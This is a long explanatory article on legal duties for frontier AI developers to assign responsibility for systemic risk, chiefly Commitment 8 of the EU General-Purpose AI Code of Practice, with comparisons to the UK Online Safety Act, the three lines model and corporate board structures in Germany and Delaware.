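# Legal requirements for AI developers to assign responsibility for systemic risk to named people

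## What does it mean to make a person responsible for an AI model's systemic risk?

Several laws and codes now require the few companies that develop the most capable AI models to decide who on their staff deals with the risk that a model causes large-scale harm. The European Union has the most detailed rule. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce such risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, offers them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Commitment 8 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers the allocation of responsibility inside the company. The United Kingdom's *Online Safety Act 2023*, a law about internet services, goes further in one respect, because the regulator can require a company to name a senior manager, who can then face prosecution.

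### Systemic risk and providers

The European Commission's *Article 3* text of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. A model that gives thousands of people competent help with breaking into power companies' networks would pose a systemic risk, unlike a chatbot that promises one customer the wrong refund. Georgetown University's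 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) lists four risks that companies following the Code must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation.

"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard changes as those models improve. Because this is awkward to apply, the Act uses training computation as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, as consolidated to July 2026, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A company whose model is above the threshold can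 contest the presumption by showing, from what the model can do, that it presents no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The proxy is crude, and the people who drafted the Safety and Security chapter were worried about it. The chairs say they wrote for about 5 to 15 companies, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also cite estimates that hundreds of models will cross the threshold within a few years. The chapter's provisions on committees and chief risk officers make more sense with that small group of companies in mind.

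The Act places its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes companies established outside the Union, so a company in California can be a provider. It treats a model as on the market once it is first available there by any route, whether as a download, through a cloud service or through an interface that other software can call. The definition also covers private individuals, but nobody trains a model of this size alone, so in practice the provider is a company. A company acts only through people, and the Act's definition does not specify which people are responsible.

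### Task, answer, penalty

Making a person "responsible" for systemic risk can mean three different things. If a developer makes its head of research responsible, this may mean that dealing with the risk is now part of her job, that she has to explain herself to somebody, such as the board or a regulator, when the job goes badly, or that she can be personally penalized for it. It is clearer to call the first responsibility, the second accountability, and the third liability.

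Responsibility can mean having a task, answering to someone for it, or being legally liable, and these often do not go together. An engineer who runs safety tests has a task and answers to her manager for it, but she will not ordinarily go to court because the tests were mediocre. A company can be liable for a breach that nobody was assigned to prevent.

Legal duties to assign a risk to someone differ in how far down this road they go. There are four strengths, from weakest to strongest:

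1. The company must assign the task to a level of management. Measure 8.1 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute edition, commits companies to spread responsibilities for systemic risk across levels such as the board, the top executives and the operational teams.
2. The company must assign the task to a role. One way to satisfy the same measure includes giving the monitoring of systemic risk to an executive such as a Chief Risk Officer, who must not also run research or product development.
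3. The company must identify a named person. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, an information notice, which is a formal demand for information from the regulator, can require a company to name a senior manager in its reply.
4. The company must identify a named person whom the state can punish. Under the same Act, that manager commits an offence if the company fails to comply with the notice and he or she did not take all reasonable steps to prevent the failure.

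Assigning responsibility to a role is more precise than assigning it to a management level, but a role can stand vacant for six months, disappear in a reorganisation, or be split between two people who each think the other is responsible for the harder part. Naming a person closes those gaps at first, but the name goes out of date when that person leaves, so a duty to name somebody achieves little without a duty to keep the name current. Adding a penalty changes what the named person stands to lose.

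### The problem of many hands

The reason for such duties predates AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson, a political theorist then at Princeton, observed that many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He called this the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or by blaming everyone collectively, but Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means.

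Suppose a developer releases a new AI model. The research lead trained it on a large amount of computer code, including security research. The evaluation team planned ten days of tests on whether the model helps with cyberattacks but got four, because the product manager had fixed the launch date with a competitor's launch in mind. A lawyer summarized the test results in half a page, and the chief executive read the summary and approved the release. Two months later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital group's computers, and people want to know who decided to release a dangerous model.

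Each of these people has a reasonable excuse. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), a later chapter on the same problem, works through the main types. On the standard view, people are morally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and if they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. An excuse denies that one of these conditions was met.

The evaluator's sign-off counts as a cause even if a colleague would have signed had she refused. Thompson points out that the colleague could make the same excuse, and so could the next one, until nobody was responsible. An act therefore has to count as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had no substitute been available. The chief executive can be responsible even if she never knew about the lost six days. It is enough that she should have known that such lapses are likely when staff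 have strong reasons to finish fast. The product manager had several choices despite pressure from the competitor, though all were unpleasant, such as delaying the release by a week or releasing to fewer customers.

Thompson believes investigators could pursue individuals much further than they usually do, but he also thinks this has a limit. In the hospital case, all the individual shares of blame added together still look small compared with the harm. Punishing only the company does not solve this, since it treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, and the consequences reach individuals inside it anyway.

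Investigators may also have good political reasons not to name anyone after a disaster, which is an argument for naming the responsible people beforehand. Thompson recalls that the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately assigned no individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits would have split the commission and destroyed its credibility.

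Thompson proposes roughly this. An organisation should designate particular people in advance to oversee its structure, monitor how it makes decisions, and change what is defective or recommend changes. If they fail, "we will know whom to blame", even where many people contributed to the disaster. In the hospital case, an overseer would answer for a release process in which ten days of testing could shrink to four without anyone having to approve the cut, but not for the criminals or the training data. This charge is much narrower than "you released a dangerous model" and much easier to prove.

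Thompson admits that the proposal has drawbacks. Overseers need to be independent of the people they watch but also know a great deal about them, and that knowledge tends to come from years of friendly contact, which undermines their independence. He also concedes that it is ironic to address the problem of too many hands by adding more people, though with better-defined jobs.

The problem is severe in AI development. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) traces the machine learning pipeline from formulating a problem to deploying and monitoring a model, and finds so many contributors, in such shifting combinations, that it is extremely difficult to determine who is accountable. The invented case above involves only one company and five people, so it is if anything too simple.

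### The three lines model

Industries such as finance and aviation already have a standard way of dividing up the work of managing risk, which risk managers long called the "three lines of defence". Its main custodian, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), revised it in 2020 as the "three lines model", which IIA (2020) presents as suitable for organisations of any size or complexity. Managers who run the business own the risks it creates. A separate function helps, monitors and challenges them. Internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the work of both and reports to the board.

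*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could apply the three lines of defense model. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, found no earlier proposal detailed enough to follow. As far as he could tell from public documents, neither the big technology companies nor research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind had adopted the model by then, although the big companies had internal auditors.

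Under Schuett's scheme, the first line for the same release consists of the research lead, the product manager and, above them, the executive in charge of research or product development. They decide what tests and safeguards the model needs, and must tell the board how much risk remains. The product manager who wants the early date is now also responsible for the consequences of the shortened test. Schuett advises against splitting the executive role between two or more people, because that dilutes responsibility.

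The second line is the risk management team, led by a chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance staff. They help design the cyberattack tests, since the first line may lack the expertise, and ask why the ten days were cut to four. If the answer is poor, the chief risk officer can take the matter to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Lawyers belong in the second line only while they advise, and become part of the first once they are responsible for ensuring that the release complies with the law.

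Internal audit, the third line, has less of a stake in this launch date. Its staff might go back over the last several releases, compare the tests the company planned with the tests it ran, and check whether the risk team noticed the difference. They could also hire outsiders to attack the model and find problems that everyone else missed. Internal audit reports directly to the board. Schuett emphasizes this because non-executive directors work part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives choose to give them, which was half a page in the invented case.

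This model of oversight adds to Thompson by distinguishing between kinds of overseer. One person owns the release, another has the job of objecting to it, and a third checks whether the objections ever make a difference. Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility in much the same way and lists board oversight as a separate responsibility. But a company can assign all of these roles by job title without naming anyone. The oversight model therefore reaches only the second of the four strengths, and the names and penalties have to come from elsewhere.

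Critics of the model have substantial objections, which Schuett reports fairly. Managers in the first line have often had stronger incentives to make money than to reduce risk. Risk teams sit close to the people they monitor, may lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line shows them. The objection about skill is probably strongest in AI, where a person who can tell a good test of dangerous capabilities from a bad one is likely to have a job designing such tests. Critics also complain that the arrangement gives false comfort, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", which is the same problem of many hands that the model was supposed to solve.

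The evidence does not settle whether the three lines model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines together do so. The studies he found mostly concerned internal audit on its own. For instance, a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units that had gone without an audit. The model's popularity is weak evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% reported that their organisation followed it, though the survey left out those who had never heard of it. The financial crisis and other scandals count somewhat against the model, unless the companies concerned had implemented it badly.

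Schuett accepts that his case for the model is based on plausibility, and he suggests that AI companies ask how to implement it well instead of whether it works. This is sensible advice for a company, which can adjust the arrangement later, but it is less useful to legislators, who must decide whether to require the arrangement before anyone has shown that it works.

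## What does the EU Code of Practice require?

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires three things of companies that sign it under Commitment 8: they must define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation, give those people suitable resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. Each requirement has a numbered "Measure" with the details. Most of the commitment is Measure 8.1, which covers who is responsible for what.

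### Four responsibilities and five levels

Measure 8.1 opens with a general duty. Signatories will clearly define responsibilities for managing systemic risk across all levels of the organisation, and these include:

- **Risk oversight:** overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk.
- **Risk ownership:** managing the risk itself, including the processes for assessing and reducing it and the response to serious incidents.
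- **Risk support and monitoring:** helping those processes work and watching how well they do.
- **Risk assurance:** telling the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the processes are adequate, on the basis of internal checks and, where appropriate, external ones.

The word "include" here means that the list is open-ended but also the minimum required. The chapter's glossary defines "including" this way and extends its definitions to grammatical variants. A company can therefore add a fifth responsibility, but it cannot skip assurance, even if it has no auditors.

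The company then has to spread these responsibilities, "as suitable" for its structure and complexity, across five levels: the board in its supervisory role (or another suitable independent body, such as a council), the top executives, the relevant operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an audit department, and external ones such as outside auditors. The last two are included only "if available". This part of the measure doesn't specify which responsibility belongs at which level.

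### When the measure counts as fulfilled

Measure 8.1 is "presumed to be fulfilled" if a company meets four conditions, one for each responsibility, as appropriate for the risks its models pose. Lawyers call this kind of provision a safe harbour. A company may organise itself differently, but then it has to be ready to explain how its arrangement fulfils the measure.

| Responsibility | Who must hold it for the presumption | Version for smaller firms |
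|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One supervisory board member may hold it primarily |
| Risk ownership | Suitable top executives who also run activities that may create the risk, such as research or product; they give operational managers lower-level responsibilities | No separate version |
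| Risk support and monitoring | At least one top executive who does not run those activities | At least one top executive with this task |
| Risk assurance | A relevant party, such as a head of internal audit, with support from an audit function or equivalent, and external assurance as appropriate | The board itself periodically assesses the processes, for example by approving the company's review of its Framework |

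The smaller firms are small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff, and small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. Both categories also have financial limits.

Under the Code, the owner of a systemic risk must run the part of the business that creates it, because that person can change how it operates. Whoever monitors the risk must not run that part of the business, because they would then be judging their own decisions, such as when to launch a model. People tend to notice the monitoring rule but miss the ownership rule. A company does not meet the ownership rule if it makes its safety executive the owner of all systemic risk and gives the head of research no responsibility for it.

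The separation rule is also narrow. It bars the executive who monitors risk from being responsible for research and product, which probably rules out the chief executive. It does not specify whom the monitor reports to, who sets their pay, or whether they can stop a release, so a chief risk officer whose bonus depends on the launch date would satisfy it.

It is unclear whether the ban on combining the jobs applies to smaller firms. The text states the ban, then adds that smaller firms have at least one top executive with the monitoring task. If the ban still applied to them, that addition would be almost redundant, since every company already needs at least one such executive. The more natural reading is that a small firm's head of research is allowed to monitor her own work. This exemption would matter because a few hundred people with enough computing power can train a very capable model.

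### An invented company with 2,000 staff

A hypothetical developer has 2,000 staff, too many for the lighter versions to apply. It has a board of outside directors and a chief executive, who manages a head of research, a head of product, a chief risk officer and a head of internal audit. The Code uses "management body" to mean the company organ or organs that direct the business and oversee those who direct it. If the executives count as part of that body, the company could meet all four conditions as follows.

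1. The board's risk committee, made up of three outside directors, oversees systemic risk. It sees the full test results for each new model.
2. The head of research owns the risk from a model until its release, and the head of product owns it afterwards, including the response if criminals use the model in an attack. Each of them gives narrower responsibilities to managers below. The manager of the team that trains models to write code, for example, is responsible for cyberattack risk during training.
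3. The chief risk officer supports and monitors both of them with a staff of 40. His team carries out the risk assessment on which the release decision depends.
4. The head of internal audit, with a staff of six and an outside firm, checks every year whether the company did what its Framework promises. She reports to the risk committee.

The handover at release is the weakest point, because each owner could think a problem found that week is the other's responsibility. The company would benefit from writing down exactly when responsibility passes.

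Now suppose the chief risk officer resigns and the chief executive puts the head of research in charge of safety as well. The company no longer meets the monitoring condition, because the person who monitors the risk also runs research. Oversight, ownership and assurance have not changed, but the presumption requires all four conditions, so the company loses it for the whole of Measure 8.1.

A company that loses the presumption has not automatically broken its promise. The "must not" is part of the safe harbour, and the general duty is only to define responsibilities clearly. The company could argue that giving every responsibility to one person is the clearest possible definition. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, could answer that monitoring is one of the required responsibilities and that people who check only their own work are not usefully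 monitoring it. It could also cite the chapter's recital on interpretation, in which signatories accept that the measures should be read in light of their purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office probably has the stronger argument.

Much also depends on what "in charge of safety" covers. Engineers who train a model to refuse requests for malicious code are reducing the risk, which is an owner's job, so they can report to the head of research. That reporting line is a problem for staff who judge whether the refusals are good enough. The text does not fully separate the two roles, since risk owners manage the assessment processes while the monitoring condition covers "conducting risk assessments". A team that tests models for dangerous capabilities could plausibly fall under either role. A cautious company would let research run the routine tests during training and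 assign the assessment before release to someone who does not work for research.

### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. These resources must include people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Without this requirement, a chief risk officer with no staff and no access to the model would satisfy the monitoring condition on paper.

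The Code's provisions on resources include computing power, which would be unusual in most industries' rules on risk management. Testing an AI model thoroughly can mean running it many thousands of times, on the same chips that the research department wants for training the next model. The Code also includes access to information, which matters just as much to a board that would otherwise receive only half a page on the test results.

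The measure doesn't specify amounts of resources, and it has no safe harbour. Resources must be "appropriate" for the systemic risks, and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating those risks. The standard therefore depends on the risks rather than on what the company can spare, but it is too general to determine whether six auditors are enough for the invented company.

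Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and to make sure that the people with responsibilities take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues list seven examples of indicators:

- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the Framework clearly to staff;
- staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them;
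- incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the staff who assess risks have enough independence to do so without bias;
- anonymous surveys find that staff understand the Framework, know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so;
- staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports;
- the company tells workers every year about its whistleblower protection policy and makes the policy easy to find;
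- the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risk that the person has reasonable grounds to believe.

The surveys and the use of reporting channels are the most informative indicators because a company cannot produce good results just by writing a policy, although it does design the survey. None of the seven indicators is compulsory in itself, including not retaliating against whistleblowers, but a recital makes clear that Measure 8.3 does not affect any obligations under the EU's whistleblower directive.

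### Does the company have to name anyone?

Commitment 8 of the Code requires a company to allocate responsibilities for systemic risk, but the company does not have to tell anybody who holds them. All of the commitment's examples are job titles: Head of Research, Head of Product, Chief Risk Officer, Vice President for the Safety and Security Framework, Chief Audit Executive, and Head of Internal Audit. In places the text refers to an "individual" or a "member" of the management body, so a person has to hold the job.

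Under Measure 1.1(3), the Framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. An organisation chart with job titles but no names would be an adequate description.

Under Measure 1.4, the company gives the AI Office unredacted access to its Framework within five business days after the Framework, or an update to it, has received its internal approvals. The company cannot black out anything it wrote, but if it wrote only "the Chief Risk Officer", the AI Office receives that title without a name.

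Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish only a summary of the Framework, and only if, and insofar as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove material if publishing it would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary if all their models count as similarly safe as, or safer than, suitable reference models. A company could publish a summary that barely mentions who is responsible for what, and argue that people outside the company don't need this information to reduce the risk.

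METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, read the requirement the same way in its template for companies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The section on responsibility has blanks for companies to fill in, but none for a person's name. For monitoring, METR suggests a "Chief Risk Officer, VP of Safety & Security", or other managers who do not run the activities that create the risk. METR warns that the template may not fully adhere to the Code, so it is not an authority on the law, but it shows what a careful outside reader thought a company would need to write.

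If a company's Framework gives only job titles, the AI Office may not learn that a post is vacant. Measure 1.3 requires companies to keep the Framework up to date and to log each change with a version number and a date. If the invented company names its chief risk officer, his resignation makes the Framework wrong, and the AI Office should soon receive a corrected version. If the company gives only his title, the wording can stay the same after he leaves, and the AI Office would not learn from an update that the company is failing the monitoring condition.

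### How binding is it?

Only companies that sign the Code take on Commitment 8. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by other appropriate methods. However, Article 55(1) of the Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate its models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

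The chapter cites Article 55(1) and recital 114 as the legal text behind Commitment 8. Neither requires companies to allocate responsibility to anyone. Recital 114 comes closest, with "accountability and governance processes" as an example of risk-management policies, but recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it. They do not create duties of their own.

The legal case for Commitment 8 is therefore indirect. The Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and a large company cannot do this reliably unless particular people have the job. So allocating responsibility is part of doing what the Act requires. This is a good argument for some allocation of responsibility, but a much weaker one for these four specific responsibilities, and a provider that has not signed the Code could reasonably propose a different set.

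Commentators disagree about what a company gains by signing the Code. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a company that complies with the Code gets a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, meaning that the authorities assume it has obeyed the law unless they can show otherwise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) rejects this. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance, but they get the presumption only by complying with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies develop at the Commission's request. No harmonised standards exist yet for general-purpose models.

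The second view fits the Act better. It also fits the Code, which states in its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company that meets the four conditions in Measure 8.1 is therefore presumed to have complied with that measure, but not necessarily with its duties under Article 55(1).

The Act once let the Commission extend the Code to everyone by giving it general validity across the Union. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in 2026, deleted this power. Signing still has some legal significance because, as *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out, the Commission explicitly considers commitments under a code when it enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

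### The binding duty that covers other companies

The AI Act contains a binding duty to allocate responsibility, but it applies to different products. Article 17 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, to run a quality management system. Under Article 17(1)(m), the quality management system must include "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff" for every part of it.

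The EU AI Act requires the maker of recruitment software to document who is responsible for what, but the developer of a model that could help attack a power grid does so only if it chooses to. This difference is hard to justify in principle. If the developer also sells a high-risk system, Article 17 applies to that system but not to the model itself.

In practice the contrast is smaller, because Article 17(1)(m) is much less detailed than Commitment 8 and does not apply yet. It has no list of four responsibilities and no rule that separates monitoring from research, and it does not require names either. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such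 as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### How the wording changed

The Code has included assigning responsibility since its first draft, which appeared on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*, a law firm's summary, describes measures on "adequate ownership" of systemic risk at all organisational levels, including the executives and the board. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*, from another law firm, gives the same account. In that draft, "ownership" meant that the whole hierarchy took responsibility, but the term later became the name for one of four jobs.

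The second draft followed on 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The chairs wrote in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had expanded the Code's provisions, and some of the people they consulted thought the commitment on responsibility had become too prescriptive. The chairs thought this was partly because some readers had mistaken the draft's "key performance indicators", which are measurable signs of compliance, for compulsory requirements. Others asked which existing standards a company could follow to show that it complied.

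The chairs tried to satisfy both groups in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the Commission released on 11 March 2025 (CADE, *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). They removed the indicators and wrote most of what is now Measure 8.1, including the four responsibilities, the five levels, and the rule that the monitor must not run research or product development.

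Under the March draft, a company could qualify for the presumption either by meeting the four conditions or by following any one of four existing documents: two international risk-management standards (ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO 31000), the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or the IIA's Three Lines Model. The final text doesn't include the second option. A recital says only that signatories may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover the chapter's provisions.

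This change made the Code stricter. The Three Lines Model is so general that a company could have read it generously and claimed the presumption, perhaps without a separate risk executive. Now the company has to meet the specific conditions or defend some other arrangement.

Many of the other changes made the text softer:

- **Oversight.** The condition in the March draft required a committee of the board. A suitable independent body outside the board is now enough.
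- **Monitoring.** The March draft gave the chief risk officer the support of a central risk function and other teams, as appropriate. That sentence is gone, although Measure 8.2 still requires appropriate resources.
- **Assurance.** The March draft required internal audit to be organisationally independent of the executives and to follow industry best practices, such as the IIA's audit standards. The final text says that internal assurance activities "are appropriate".
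- **Risk culture.** The March draft gave rewards for cautious behaviour as an example of good incentives. The final text has no mention of rewards.
- **Smaller firms.** The lighter versions originally covered only small and medium-sized enterprises. The final text extends them to small mid-caps.

The change to assurance is the most serious, because the final text drops the March draft's requirement that audit staff be independent of the executives they check. The AI Office could argue that an audit department controlled by the chief executive is not "appropriate" as the glossary defines the term, but it would now have to make that argument case by case.

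The Code also expands ownership to include managing the response to serious incidents, which makes it harder for executives to claim that their responsibility ended at launch. It expands monitoring to include conducting risk assessments, which gives the monitor a substantial job and creates the overlap with ownership that caused problems for the invented company.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made whistleblower protection a separate commitment. Signatories would have promised not to retaliate against workers who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks, and to remind workers every year of an AI Office mailbox for such reports, if one existed. The final Code includes whistleblower protection only as the last two examples of a healthy risk culture, which is weaker than a commitment. The final wording is broader in some respects, since it protects anyone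 who obtained the information through work for the company and lists forms of retaliation such as dismissal, demotion and legal action.

The chairs still seem concerned about whistleblower protection. In their statement accompanying the final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they describe current legal protections as limited and recommend that the AI Office create a dedicated channel for anonymous reports. They also mention "challenging legal constraints" on the drafting, but do not say whether these explain this change.

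Neither the March draft nor the final text required companies to name anyone. The drafters softened the text by reducing the requirements for the people in the roles, such as the requirement that auditors be independent.

### The Commission's study of Commitment 8

More than a year after the Code appeared, it was still unclear how companies should apply Commitment 8. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study dated 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret the commitment and what providers should prioritise when they implement it. The study covers all three measures but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. Its listed author is the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission department that includes the AI Office.

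The study uses the three usual methods of legal interpretation: literal (the ordinary meaning of the words), systematic (the surrounding text and related law) and teleological (the provision's purpose). It also considers two general principles of EU law: proportionality, under which a burden should not exceed what its aim justifies, and *effet utile*, under which courts prefer a reading that gives a provision practical effect. It then compares the three measures with best practices in other safety-critical industries and produces implementation priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The published abstract mentions the priorities and checklist but does not list their contents.

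The study does not change the text of the Code, but it could influence how the AI Office reads it, since signatories accept in the chapter's recitals that they will interpret it in line with AI Office guidance. It is debatable whether a study of this kind counts as guidance.

The same methods suggest that the Code does not require companies to name people. Read literally, it lets a company "clearly define responsibilities" by job title. The systematic reading agrees, since the Framework need only describe how the company allocates responsibility. The teleological reading gives some support to requiring names. If the aim is to make sure that somebody manages the risk, a title that nobody holds defeats the aim, and *effet utile* counts against any reading that allows this. But that argument only shows that somebody must hold the job, not that the company must put the person's name in the Framework,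 which the drafters could easily have required.

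## How does the EU duty fit different boards and owners?

Commitment 8 assigns most of its responsibilities to parts of a company's "management body". Because company law differs between countries, some developers have a body that matches this term almost exactly, while others have to work out who belongs to it.

The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines a management body as "a corporate organ appointed pursuant to national law" with two functions. The executive function is to set the company's strategy and manage its daily operations, and the supervisory function is to oversee the executives' decisions. Depending on national law, different people within the body or separate parts of it may perform these functions.

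### One board or two

A German stock corporation fits this definition directly because it has two boards. The *Vorstand* (management board) runs the company. The *Aufsichtsrat* (supervisory board) appoints the members of the Vorstand for terms of up to five years and supervises them. Nobody may sit on both boards at once. If the invented developer with 2,000 staff were a German stock corporation, its head of research and its chief risk officer could each hold a seat on the Vorstand, and a committee of the Aufsichtsrat could oversee them.

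Even in Germany, the overseers may have less power than they appear to. The Aufsichtsrat cannot take over management, so it can block the release of a model only if releases are on the company's list of decisions that need its consent. If it refuses, the Vorstand can ask the shareholders to overrule it, which takes three quarters of the votes cast. The Code does not require overseers to have a veto, so a company could leave releases off the list and still meet the oversight condition.

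Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a single (or "unitary") board. Section 141(a) of its corporation statute provides for a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" the board. In practice, companies are nearly always managed under the board's direction rather than by the board itself. The directors are mostly part-time outsiders, the chief executive is often the only executive among them, and officers without board seats run the company. British companies also have one board, but the finance director and other executives sit on it more often.

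A unitary board combines executive and supervisory roles in one body. All its directors vote on the same decisions and owe the same basic duties, and the chief executive may chair the meetings at which the board reviews her work. To identify "the management body in its supervisory function", a company with such a board has to exclude the executives and treat the remaining directors as that body.

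This is easy enough for risk oversight, because American boards already use committees of outside directors for audit and pay. The voluntary commitment that the White House and leading developers announced in 2026 also requires each company to designate an independent board committee to oversee the team that runs its internal controls, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

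National law prescribes hardly any governing bodies for some companies. The French developer Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*. French law requires this form of company to have a president and leaves most other arrangements to its articles of association. The bodies such a company has "pursuant to national law" are therefore largely the ones its founders chose.

### Does a head of research belong to the management body?

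The duty is hardest to apply to executives. Measure 8.1 assigns risk ownership, and risk support and monitoring, to "members of the management body in its executive function". Its examples include a Head of Research, a Head of Product and a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework", but people in these jobs at American companies usually have no seat on the board. Either the examples are wrong, or "member of the management body" does not mean "member of the board".

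The glossary defines a management body as a corporate organ. Delaware law puts a company's board in charge, so the board is that organ, and a vice president is an employee who works for it. On this literal reading, only executives with board seats qualify. A company would need at least two of them, because the executive who owns the risk must run research or product development and the one who monitors it must not.

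Many American developers could not meet that test. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Sam Altman was the only executive on its board. If he owned the risk, nobody else on the board could monitor it. Anthropic's chief executive and president are both on its board, so it could just about comply if the president ran neither research nor product. OpenAI could solve the problem by giving its safety chief a board seat, but this would put another subordinate of the chief executive on the body that supervises him, which the drafters probably did not want.

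The purposive reading interprets the rule according to its purpose, as the chapter's recital on interpretation requires. Under this reading, companies should assign ownership of systemic risk to people who can change how they train and release models, and monitoring to someone senior enough to object. A head of research who directs 600 researchers and controls most of the company's chips can make such changes whether or not she attends board meetings.

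One can treat a Delaware company's board and senior officers together as the management body, with the officers as its executive part. The glossary gives this reading some support because it includes "day-to-day management" in the executive function, and at a Delaware company that is the work of officers rather than outside directors. Delaware's statute also provides for officers, whom the board typically appoints.

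The structure of Measure 8.1 supports the same reading. Its list of levels puts "relevant operational teams" directly below the executive function, and a head of research without a board seat has to fit at one of the listed levels. Under the measure, she is the person who delegates to operational managers, which would make no sense if she were one of them.

EU banking law also uses the term "management body". The EU's 2013 directive on the supervision of banks defines it in similar words but adds that it includes "the persons who effectively direct the business". The directive also has a separate category, "senior management", for executives who answer to the management body for daily operations. The Code has neither the added wording nor the separate category. This probably favours the wider reading of "management body", because the Code has no other place for the heads of research and product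 whom it uses as examples. A literalist could still argue that the drafters left out the wider wording on purpose.

The abstract of the European Commission's study of Commitment 8 takes no position on whether a "member" needs a board seat. One of the principles it considers, *effet utile*, counts heavily against the literal reading, that a member does need one. Under that reading, an ordinary American company could not use the safe harbour, and most of the safe harbour's own examples would be mistakes.

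The purposive reading is better, but it needs a lower limit on seniority. A large technology company can have hundreds of vice presidents, some four levels below the chief executive. If any of them counts as a member of the management body, the company can assign responsibility for systemic risk to someone who has never met a director. A sensible limit would require the person to report directly to the chief executive or the board and to have company-wide authority in his or her field.

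That limit matches existing advice. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that the research team, ultimately led by the head of research, report to the chief executive, and that the risk management team, ultimately led by the chief risk officer, report to the board or its risk committee. Neither executive needs a board seat for this. The arrangement also gives the chief risk officer a separate line to the board, which the Code omits. Without one, bad news may reach the directors late because it must go through the chief executive.

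### Which company in the group is the provider?

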